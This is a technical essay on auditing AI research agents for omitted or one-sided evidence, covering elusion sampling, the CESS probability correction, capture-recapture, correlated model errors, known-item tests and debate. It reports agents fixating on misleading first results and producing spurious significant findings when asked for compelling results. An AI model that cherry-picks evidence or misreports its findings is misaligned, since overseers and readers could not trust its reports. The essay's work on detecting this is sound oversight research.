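The most influential protocol comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois told each side how to check its review if it used software to exclude documents. The side draws 500 documents that its review marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case then judges all 3,000 in a single batch, without knowing which group each came from.

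The other side then receives a table of the results, the recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant document that the sample newly uncovered, apart from legally privileged ones. The two sides negotiate over whether the review is complete, and if they can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides. The two sides can also negotiate different sample sizes. If the discarded groups hold a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the reviewing side continues the review and repeats the test as needed.

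The court described a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but did not treat the number as decisive. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and material. An AI audit should do the same, because high recall does not make a search adequate if the sample turns up a large trial that contradicts the report.

Grossman was the special master in that case, and she and Cormack later adapted the order into a general protocol. The Future Society and IEEE's guidelines use similar numbers:

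| Protocol | Accepted documents | Rejected or unread documents | Recall benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler Chicken order (2018) | 500 | 500 that people rejected, 2,000 that software excluded | 70% to 80% |
| Grossman and Cormack (2020) | 400 | 400 that people rejected, 1,600 that software excluded, 1,600 that a keyword search excluded | 70% to 80% |
| The Future Society and IEEE (2023) | 400 | 3,400 by default | 75% |

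Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of 1,600 contains nothing relevant, at most 0.23% of the excluded documents are relevant. The rule of three gives 0.19%. Their figure is the upper end of a two-sided confidence interval, which is slightly more cautious.

The Future Society and IEEE recommend adjusting the sample size of 3,400 to how common relevant documents are. They suggest sampling 2,230 documents if at least 10% of the collection is relevant and 12,050 if less than 1% is. They also have a stricter test for keyword searches that exclude documents before the review begins. A reviewer reads 6,000 of the excluded documents, and the search should have kept about ten relevant documents for each relevant one it excluded. A sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one document of any type that makes up one in 2,000 of those excluded.

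These protocols are for collections that can run to millions of documents, but a proportionately smaller sample from a smaller collection would give a less precise estimate. The precision of an estimated percentage depends mainly on the number of documents sampled, as long as they are a small part of the collection. Auditing an agent's 9,600 discarded documents to this standard would therefore mean reading a substantial share of them.

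US courts have not settled on a single test. Ahmadia and colleagues cite rulings from 2018 and 2023 that discuss elusion testing as a way to validate a review. The ACEDS article on elusion reports that two courts have more recently rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone, one in a case over sexual assault claims against Uber and the other in an April 2025 ruling on insulin pricing. The insulin court was reluctant to dictate a method but found that the defendant's proposal could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Both courts ordered sampling from all three groups, as in the Broiler Chicken case. The article's author had advised the plaintiffs in the Uber and insulin cases.

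### Review by generative models

Lawyers now also use large language models to judge documents one by one from written instructions. *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Winston & Strawn, found no legal authority that had declared this use of generative AI reasonable. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the existing statistical tests apply whatever technology makes the decisions. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such a tool, but their argument is sound, because an elusion test needs only the system's decisions and an independent reviewer.

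Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing a generative model both before and after the main review. Experts first refine the instructions on a small, varied set of documents. They then test the model on a random sample of about 1,000 from the full collection, and go ahead only if its recall and precision meet criteria set in advance. They test again at the end, because the collection may have changed or people may have overridden some of the model's decisions. A new model or new instructions may also call for a new test. The model's explanations can help reviewers spot mistakes, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how the model reached its decision and are no substitute for sampling.

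The Redgrave study suggests that these models can do well. Relativity's generative tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the Mallinckrodt collection, compared with 64% for the team of 24. *Results Are In*, by Keeling and Mangum, who co-wrote the study, explains that they deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. However, the study covers only one collection and one standard of relevance.

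If a model can judge relevance this well, an auditor could have it read all 9,600 discarded documents. At a recall of 88%, it would have an 88% chance of catching one decisive trial, far better than a random sample of any practical size. Judging whether a given document is relevant is also easier than identifying what a report left out. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the irrelevant documents, a person would have about 96 false alarms to check. The greater danger is that the second model rejects the same trial for the same reason as the first. The auditor should therefore use a different model and have a person judge a random sample of the documents that both models rejected.

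## Correcting for selective reading with logged probabilities

Sampling the passed-over documents requires someone to read them. The agent has already read part of the pool, but it chose what to read, so its selection may favor one side. If the harness recorded how likely the agent was to open each document, an auditor can correct for this bias. Xiao and colleagues' method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), uses only the documents the agent opened to estimate which side the whole pool favors. It can show that the agent's reading was lopsided, but it can't identify a missing document.

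### Scores and averages

Each document in the pool gets an evidence score, *Y*, between −1 and +1. A document scores +1 if it fully supports one side of the question, −1 if it fully supports the other, and 0 if it favours neither. The pool average is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of documents, *N*. The opened average is the average score of only the documents the agent read, and it can be far from the pool average.

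Suppose a pool has four documents and the agent opens one of them at random, with these probabilities:

| Document | Score | Selection probability | Score ÷ (4 × probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| B | +1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| C | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| D | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |

The pool average is 0, but the expected score of the opened document is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. More draws with the same probabilities wouldn't remove this bias, because their average would approach 0.6.

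The last column shows the score corrected by inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson described in 1952. The agent opens C or D a quarter as often as A or B, so each opening of C or D counts four times as much. The corrected score is 0.625 in 80% of draws and −2.5 in the other 20%, so its average is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, the same as the pool average.

The correction is right on average but inaccurate on any single draw. It never gives the true average, 0, and one of the estimates it can give, −2.5, is outside the range of possible averages. Its standard deviation is 1.25, so the auditor would have to average about 156 independent draws to reduce that to 0.1, and few agents open that many documents.

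### The full estimator

CESS adds predictions to reduce this variation, and a second weight for searches that end early. The estimate before any further adjustment is

*estimate = m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)*

where the sum runs over the rounds the search completed, with one document opened in each, and

- *mₜ* is a model's prediction of the score of the document opened in round *t*, made before the search began;
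- *m̄* is the average prediction for all *N* documents, including those the agent never opened;
- *pₜ* is the selection probability of the opened document;
- *sₜ* is the probability that the search would last until round *t*;
- *K* is the maximum number of rounds.

Only the prediction errors now need weighting. If the model predicts +0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D, the estimate after one draw is either 0.3125 or −1.25, so it varies half as much as before. If the model wrongly predicts +0.5 for all four, the estimate varies more but still averages 0.

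The weight *sₜ* matters when an agent tends to stop once it has found support. If half of all searches end after the first document, the second round counts double in the searches that reach it. Xiao and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the pool average in expectation, no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct and the agent could have opened any document in any round.

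Because a short search still gives erratic estimates, CESS then pulls the result towards the average prediction:

*CESS = m̄ + λ (estimate − m̄)*

The coefficient *λ* ranges from 0, which leaves only the prediction, to 1, which keeps the whole correction. CESS also limits the result to between −1 and +1. These steps make the estimate steadier but remove the guarantee. In the four-document example, with every prediction at 0, limiting the corrected scores to this range and then halving them gives 0.3125 or −0.5, which average 0.15 instead of 0.

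Sometimes the agent could not have opened part of the pool, for instance because of a paywall. If that part is a share *ρ* of the documents, their scores could lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so the auditor can give only an interval of width 2*ρ* for the pool average. If a quarter of the trials are inaccessible and the rest average 0.4, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55. In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the interval contained the true value all 16,000 times. But with so few documents accessible, the interval is about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide, so it excludes very few possible values.

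### How accurate the correction is

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from a collection of medical reviews that DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MS2*. The questions had 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two open models each ran a four-round search on every question three times, once with the studies in their original order, once with supporting studies first, and once with opposing studies first, which made 1,200 runs.

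They also analysed 216 runs of the public research agent from their document-order experiment on 36 debate questions. They had replaced the agent's search tool with one that drew from a fixed set of documents and recorded every probability. The main analysis used the first two documents of each run.

In the results below, error is the average distance between the estimate and the pool average. Order sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when the same documents come with the supporting ones first instead of the opposing ones.

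| Method | Medical: error | Medical: order sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened average | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction with *λ* = 1 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the opened average, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and order sensitivity by 39.4% on the medical questions. With the public agent, it reduced error by 60.1% and order sensitivity by 87.2%, but the predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read, would have reduced error by 58.0%. The full correction did slightly worse than the opened average on the medical questions, because four documents are too few for a guarantee about averages to help much.

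Even with CESS, the estimate for the public agent fell in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) in 31% of runs, compared with 49% for the opened average and 33% for prediction alone. One corrected run is therefore weak evidence about which side the pool supports.

Pulling any estimate towards a fixed number makes it less sensitive to document order, so some of the improvement doesn't come from the logged probabilities. To measure what the probabilities add, Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method at the same level of error, in 28 combinations of dataset, model, search length and prediction. CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 of them, and they detected no difference in the other 18. When they matched the methods on order sensitivity, CESS had higher error in 10 combinations and lower error in three. They didn't adjust either set of counts for the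 number of comparisons.

Longer searches gave similar results. In runs of up to ten rounds on 36 debate questions, CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.243 for a baseline that moved the opened average three quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. Removing the selection probabilities from CESS left its error almost unchanged, at 0.307, but raised its order sensitivity from 0.161 to 0.435. The probabilities therefore do little for accuracy and are most useful for keeping the search tool's ranking from affecting the audit.

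### Measuring how the search shaped the reading

An auditor may also want to know how far a search policy, meaning the agent's rules for choosing documents and stopping, skewed what the agent read. Comparing corrected estimates can't show this. Suppose the agent searches the same pool twice, once with supporting documents first and once with opposing documents first, and reads very different evidence. A successful correction moves both estimates to the pool average, so they no longer differ. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for every estimator whose expected value is the pool average under all the policies compared.

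The auditor can compare the corrected estimate with the plain average over the documents the system opened in the same run. A large gap suggests one-sided reading, but in a short search it could easily be noise. The auditor also can't tell from the gap how much of it comes from the system's choice of documents and how much from its decision to stop.

To separate them, Xiao and colleagues reran searches with one decision changed at a time. Either the agent's search policy or a uniform random draw chose the documents, and the search ended either when the agent decided to stop or after a fixed ten rounds. They ran each of the four combinations three times on 200 medical questions with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 runs. The effect of selection is the opened average under the agent's choices minus the opened average under random choices, with the search length fixed.

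The selection effects were fairly repeatable, with a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The stopping effects had a reliability of only about 0.10, so three repeats are too few to show that stopping skewed the evidence on a particular question. As the theorem predicts, differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the selection effects, at 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other.

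A document-order test is simpler because it needs no probabilities. The auditor reorders the search results and checks whether the answer changes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran such a test on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented the people and events in the questions so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document.

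Listing the misleading document first made nine of the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses left the result for the tenth unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, the researchers detected an order effect in only one. The searching models had just three tool calls, so the contrast may partly reflect how little they could read. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) likewise describes research agents that fixate on what they retrieve first.

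Correcting for selective reading can't fix how an agent uses the evidence it opened. In runs where the misleading document came first and the model also opened the document supporting the right answer, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of 58 runs, while MiniMax M2.5 adopted it in 66% of 181. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. When told to search for contrary evidence, MiniMax opened such evidence 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

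The user's suggestion also affected what the searches found. It reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 40 points each, mostly because their searches were less likely to return any document supporting the right answer. CESS can't detect this loss if the pool contains only the returned results.

### Obtaining the probabilities

For commercial agents, the hardest assumption to meet is the first, that the auditor knows the selection probabilities. In the CESS experiments, software drew each document at random from probabilities it had calculated. A hosted agent opens a page without reporting any such probability. Some models can report the probability of each word they produce, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists this feature as unsupported, and its *Using GPT-5.2* lists it as available only with reasoning switched off. Even where the feature is available, a model that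 has already chosen a result in its reasoning will probably assign that result a probability close to 1 and leave almost nothing for the others.

A customer who runs their own search tool can create the probabilities. For example, the harness could follow the agent's choice nine times in ten and otherwise open a random document from the pool. Every document would then have a known chance of selection, and no weight would exceed 10. But in a large pool the agent's choices would barely affect the estimate, which would depend on the few documents the harness drew at random. The auditor might as well take a simple random sample. CESS is more useful when the harness spreads its choices, for instance by drawing documents in proportion to relevance scores, but the agent will then sometimes have to read a less promising document.

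The auditor could instead estimate the probabilities by repeating the search. Agents vary enough for this to be informative. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* that repeated runs on the same question can differ substantially in their findings and citations, and that variation in the early steps matters most. Since later choices depend on earlier ones, the auditor would have to restart many times from the same point. A document with a probability of 0.005, about the lowest in the 4,800 runs, would come up only once in 200 restarts on average.

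Estimated weights can also leave most of the distortion uncorrected. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tried them on an evaluation that had kept only the problems a model solved correctly. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem closed only 23% to 34% of the gap between the result for those problems and the result for all problems. Xiao and colleagues found that estimated probabilities worked about as well as exact ones in a simulation, but *λ* was set to 0.05, which gave the probabilities little influence on the result.

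Replaying works better for an agent that analyses data, because the auditor needs only a ratio. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reset an agent after it finished and reran it on subsamples of the data. They then divided how often it chose the same analysis when the result looked favourable by how often it chose that analysis overall. Suppose the hospital's agent reports a benefit with a p-value of 0.03, meaning a 3% chance of a result at least that strong if the supplement does nothing. If the agent is twice as likely to choose that analysis when the result looks this good as it is overall, Bayes' rule doubles the p-value to 0.06.

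Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, and the correction brought that rate close to the intended 5%. It requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable, but it works on commercial agents whose internal probabilities are hidden.

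### A pool the agent can reach

The second assumption is that the pool of documents is fixed and the agent could open any of them in any round. CESS requires the number of documents and a prediction for each, so it can't be used on the open web. A commercial agent can meet the fixed-pool part of the assumption if the customer restricts it to a closed archive and can list the contents.

The second half conflicts with ordinary behaviour, because an agent rarely has reason to open the same document twice. The software in the CESS experiments could select a document again, and it then counted again. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) developed weights for choosing from a shrinking pool, and *Active Testing* (2021) applied them to the evaluation of models. As *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) sets them out, the weight of the *m*th of *M* documents read from a pool of *N*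 is

*1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1)*

where *q* is the document's selection probability among those still unread. If every unread document is equally likely, each weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. The formula takes *M* as fixed in advance, so an agent that decides for itself when to stop would need a further correction.

### Weights and scores

CESS also gives every document in the pool equal weight. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the main handbook for medical reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn that counting how many studies point each way ignores each study's size and the strength of its effect. They call counts based on statistical significance "unacceptable", because a study too small to detect a benefit counts as showing none.

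The medical scores in the CESS tests are close to such a count. Each score is the probability that a study found a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it found a significant decrease. A large trial that shows a treatment has no effect and a tiny, inconclusive trial can therefore both score 0.

Suppose the hospital's four favourable trials had 100 patients each and score +1, while the two omitted trials, with 300 and 450 patients, score 0. The equally weighted average is 0.67, but weighting by patient numbers reduces it to 0.35. CESS can use weights set in advance, and an overseer could set them for any agent, commercial or not. With equal weights, a single decisive document also has little effect on the average. In the hospital's archive of 412 documents, changing one trial's score from +1 to −1 moves the average by less than 0.005.

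The last assumption is that the scores are correct. In *MS2*, DeYoung and colleagues used a model to label the direction of each finding. The labels of individual studies matched those of the reviews only 53.8% of the time. They attribute the mismatches to contradictory evidence, though labelling errors may also contribute. Xiao and colleagues measured error against averages of these same scores, so their results don't show whether the scores were correct.

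This assumption is the easiest to meet with a commercial agent. The correction needs true scores only for the documents the agent opened, so experts could score those by hand and use predicted scores for the rest of the pool. They should take the most care with the documents the agent was least likely to open, because the weighting magnifies any mistake in those scores.

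## Searching again independently to estimate what was never found

If the hospital's agent never searched for the supplement under its chemical name, trials filed under that name won't appear in its log. In a closed archive, an auditor can still find them by sampling. The open web has no complete list to sample from, so the auditor has to search it again and compare the two sets of results.

### Running the second search

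1. Give a second searcher, either a person or another model, the question and the materiality rule, but not the first report, its log or its queries.
2. Have the second searcher write new queries with different wording, such as the supplement's chemical and brand names.
3. Use a different search engine or index.
4. Add queries for the opposite conclusion, such as "supplement no benefit" or "supplement falls", and keep their results separate.
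5. Merge duplicates, so that a trial's preprint and journal article count as one. Then have someone judge relevance without knowing which search found each document.
6. List the relevant documents that both searches found and those that only one found.

If only the second search found a document and the materiality rule covers it, the first report has a definite gap.

Rewording a search can recover documents that the database held but the first search missed. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* checked the searches behind nine medical reviews in two large databases and found that they had retrieved 256 of the 302 studies the reviews eventually included. One search missed 14 of its review's 51 studies, although the databases held all 14. The gains can be small. In *Modular literature review*, 29 extra searches produced 25 records, of which the original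 review had probably missed four. A reviewer had seen one of those four and wrongly rejected it.

Searching a different index can help find documents that the first one doesn't hold. According to *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, three databases together can find 96% of the references across many reviews, but a single review still has about a 30% chance of missing more than 5% of its own references.

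### Estimating what both searches missed

The overlap between two searches can also indicate how many documents neither found. The Danish marine biologist C.G.J. Petersen was the first to use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate a population of plaice. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, explain it with fish in a lake. Someone catches some fish, tags them, puts them back, and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

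With documents, the first search does the tagging. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give the formula

*N = Mn / m*

where *M* is the number of relevant documents the first search found, *n* the number the second found, *m* the number in both, and *N* the estimated total.

Suppose the first search finds 60 relevant documents, the second finds 50, and 40 are in both. The first search found 40 of the second's 50, so its recall is about 80%. If 60 documents are 80% of the total, the total is 75, which is also what the formula gives (60 × 50/40). The two searches together found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 documents and missed about five.

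For small numbers, Spoor and colleagues recommend a corrected version, (*M* + 1)(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which also gives about 75 here. Its 95% confidence interval extends to about 81, so the searches may have missed as many as 11.

### Documents that neither search can reach

The formula assumes that finding a document in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose 25 more relevant trials appeared in Japanese journals that neither search engine covers. The true total is 100, but the searches find 60 and 50 documents with 40 in both, so the estimate is still 75. The auditor believes the searches found 93% of the evidence when they found 70 of the 100 trials, or 70%. The confidence interval doesn't help, because it allows for chance but not for documents that neither search can find.

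The estimate can be too low even if both searches can reach every document. Suppose 50 relevant documents are easy to find and 50 are hard, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each search finds about 50 documents, and about 41 are in both, so the estimated total is about 61. Together the searches find about 59, so the auditor would estimate that about two relevant documents are missing when the actual number is about 41.

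Queries for the opposite conclusion can make the estimate of missed documents far too high. If the first search found mostly favourable trials and the second looked only for unfavourable ones, few documents would be in both, and the calculation would wrongly treat that small overlap as evidence that many documents were missed. The auditor should leave the results of those queries out of the calculation, even though they may be the most useful part of the second search.

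### Results from medical reviews

Spoor and colleagues tested the method on trials in one diabetes journal, comparing a database search with a search by hand. Stelfox and colleagues applied it to a review of trauma care. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available*, applied it to a review of patient rounds in intensive care.

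| Review and stage | Articles found | Estimated total | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor: trials in one journal | 158 | 160 | 158–164 |
| Stelfox: full-text stage, two databases | 174 | 186 | 180–194 |
| Stelfox: full-text stage, three databases | 186 | 236 | 211–284 |
| Stelfox: articles in the final review | 40 | 43 | 40–46 |
| Lane: initial database search | 4,462 | 28,839 | 12,393–70,990 |
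| Lane: full-text stage | 133 | 169 | 152–202 |
| Lane: articles in the final review | 38 | 48 | 39–131 |

Stelfox's full-text estimates show how misleading a narrow interval can be. After searches of two databases, the model estimated that 12 articles were missing. The third database supplied exactly 12, but the overlaps among all three then implied that another 50 were missing. The second interval lies entirely above the first.

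The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and colleagues in which switching models raised the estimated number of missing articles from 82 to 127 in one review and from 140 to 188 in another.

Nobody knew the true totals in these reviews. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, used a collection where the answer was known: 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. Five classifiers, each ranking the documents in its own way, took turns proposing what to read next. After 500 documents they had found 92 relevant ones, of which exactly one classifier had proposed 40 and exactly two had proposed 33. Chao's estimator, a version of capture-recapture for several searches, uses those two counts:

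*N = 92 + 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 116*

This estimate was close to the true total, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145. But every classifier had access to the whole collection. Bron and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound when some documents are harder to find than others.

A searcher can also use these estimates to decide when to stop. In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) tried this on a review of osteoporosis care. At the first stage of screening, the searches had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 articles (68%), which suggested that the search should continue. The researchers called for more studies before anyone relied on the method.

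Stelfox and colleagues suggest stopping once searchers have found an estimated 80% of the articles. In their review, that rule would have ended the full-text search after two databases, when the searchers appeared to have found 94% (174/186). The later estimate put that share at only 74%. Stopping there would have missed one of the 40 articles in the final review, a small loss unless that article is the decisive trial. Bron and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule that uses the top of the confidence interval instead of the estimate.

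### How independent two AI searches are

The easiest way to search a second time is to run the same agent again, and its results can differ a great deal between runs. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. Its reports cited a median of 79 web addresses, but a typical pair of reports shared only slightly more than 1% of the addresses cited in either. Two reports with 79 addresses each and two in common would give an estimated total of about 3,100 addresses.

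That figure would be a poor measure of missing evidence, because many web pages repeat the same facts. An auditor should count distinct trials or findings rather than web addresses. Pykälä and Kaski found more agreement on the names the reports mentioned, especially for hacker groups and countries, which come from fairly small and well-known sets. They studied only one system and one prompt.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found similarly low overlap between runs of three companies' research tools, and suggested treating recurring papers as a "high confidence set". These may be a good starting point for a reader, but an auditor can learn more from a relevant trial that only one run found.

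Low overlap also doesn't establish that two runs miss different evidence. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the queries from five runs of an agent on each question. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, average query similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, on a scale where 1 means identical. On two other sets, it was still above 0.54 in the third round, so repeated runs there were searching for much the same things.

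Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

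Two 2026 studies found the same problem when models act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)).

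Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Across the six leading models tested, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07.

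These experiments measured judgements, not searches, so their figures can only illustrate the danger. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents and two models each find 70. If their searches were independent, both would find the same 49 documents and the estimated total would be correct. With a correlation of 0.42, they would share about 58 and the estimated total would fall to 84. Together the models would have found 82 documents, so the auditor would estimate that two were missing when 18 were.

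Two different models can also share a search index. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked lead authors from 207 computer science projects which earlier papers had advanced their work or could have done so. It then tested whether search systems could find those papers among 191,000 others, given only each project's starting question. The best embedding retriever, which ranks papers by similarity of meaning, placed 48% of them in its top 20. Agents that could query such a retriever repeatedly did no better, at 42%. Having GPT-4.1 reword the questions or split them into several queries didn't consistently help either.

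The task was unusually hard because the useful papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the authors had rejected. Trials of a named supplement should be easier to find. Still, the result is a reason to change the search tool as well as the wording. Claude Fable 5.1 found about as many of the papers with plain keyword matching as with the embedding retriever, although it may have seen the finished projects in training.

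Search engines with different names can share an index. Gemini, for example, relies on Google Search. Their results can still differ. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that only 18% of the sources returned by either Google's AI Overviews or its ordinary search appeared in both, a much larger difference than between two runs of the same engine. Different pages may still come from the same publishers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, but about half came from websites that did appear there. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines depend on a concentrated set of shared sources for less well-known subjects.

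The best second searcher therefore differs from the first in as many ways as possible. For the hospital, that might be a medical librarian using a specialist database. If the auditor has to use a model, a small open model with a keyword index may add more than another leading model with the same web search. The small model will return more irrelevant documents, but the relevance check can remove them.

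### Known-item tests

An auditor who knows of some relevant documents can check whether the system finds them. The hospital's pharmacists might list ten trials from conference proceedings and old reference lists, without showing the list to the agent. After the run, the auditor looks up each trial in the log and the report. If a trial never appeared in the results, the auditor searches for it by title. If this search finds the trial, the agent's queries missed it. Otherwise, the index may not contain it.

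If the known documents are a random sample of all the relevant ones, the result also sets a lower limit on recall. A search with 70% recall would find all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Finding all ten therefore implies a recall of at least 74% with 95% confidence. Showing a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence would require finding all of 59 known documents.

Bron and colleagues describe the Target method, a stopping rule based on this idea. Reviewers read random documents until they have found ten relevant ones, then start a new search without using any information about those ten. They stop when the new search has found all ten. Reading at random makes the sample fair, but it requires a closed collection and takes a long time when relevant documents are rare. Documents that experts already know are usually prominent, so a search that finds them all may still miss obscure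 ones.

Medical librarians use known items to test search filters, which are standard sets of search terms for finding trials. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three filters on 1,456 trials from 105 reviews. Their overall recall was 98%, 94% and 91%, but the filter with 91% missed 23 trials in a single review, so a filter with high overall recall can still miss many trials on a particular question.

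Research agents do much worse on broader tasks. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. In a retest, the best of three newer agents found 25.1%, and the increase came mainly from listing more papers. An agent can reasonably leave out many papers that an expert would cite, so these figures don't measure material omissions.

In a closed archive, the auditor can also plant a document to test a specific weakness. For example, an invented trial could report falls and use only the drug's chemical name. The invented trial could affect the agent's conclusions, so the auditor should use a copy of the archive and discard the resulting report.

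### Exploring rival hypotheses before committing

An agent is less likely to miss a whole line of evidence if it considers several possible answers before settling on one. Zhou and colleagues examined where failed searches first went irrecoverably wrong. About 78% of failures on the BrowseComp benchmark began with the choice of what to explore, compared with about 6% on the GAIA benchmark, where agents more often made mistakes when combining evidence.

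The HypoSearch method first has a model decide whether a question has several plausible directions. If it does, the model proposes up to five hypotheses, and a separate search explores each one without access to the others. Each search returns the evidence for and against its hypothesis, along with anything unresolved. Another model compares the findings and either answers the question or proposes refined hypotheses for another round. For the hospital, the hypotheses might be that the supplement works, that it works only in patients under 70, that it has no effect, and that it does more harm than good.

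On a small set of BrowseComp questions, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and taking a majority vote reached 56.7%. With another model, Kimi K2.5, HypoSearch used about 132 tool calls per question, compared with about 205 for the five separate searches. That is still many more than a single search, which took about 42 calls in one of the tests.

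The gains were smaller on ResearchRubrics, the benchmark most like writing a research report, where scores rose by 0.9 to 4.9 points over a single search. HypoSearch also scored lower with only two or three hypotheses, sometimes below the simpler methods. The same model proposes all the hypotheses, so HypoSearch runs no search for an explanation the model doesn't propose. An overseer can reduce this risk by adding hypotheses from someone who knows the subject.

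*SHELDON* (2026) extends the approach by having a model map both the possible kinds of answer and the kinds of evidence that could bear on them. The map shows how often the system has tried each region, and the model is told to start with the least explored. An auditor could use such a map to choose queries for the second search. If the hospital's map showed that the agent had never searched the region for safety studies, the auditor could start there.

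## Giving an opposing model the same sources

A second search may find trials that the report lacks, but someone still has to show the reader why they matter. An overseer can give this job to an opposing model, a second AI system that has the same evidence as the first and earns a reward for proving that the report left out something important. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then examines what the two systems present and doesn't have to search for omissions.

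### From an omission to a quotation

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum debate. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

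If the source material is too long for the judge to read, the systems can reveal small parts of it, as long as they can't fake them. In the hospital's case, the opposing model might quote the sentence in which the 450-patient trial reports no benefit, and give its location in the archive so that software can confirm it is there. The judge then only has to decide whether this passage changes the conclusion, rather than whether anything is missing. If the quotation is misleading out of context, the first system can quote the lines around it.

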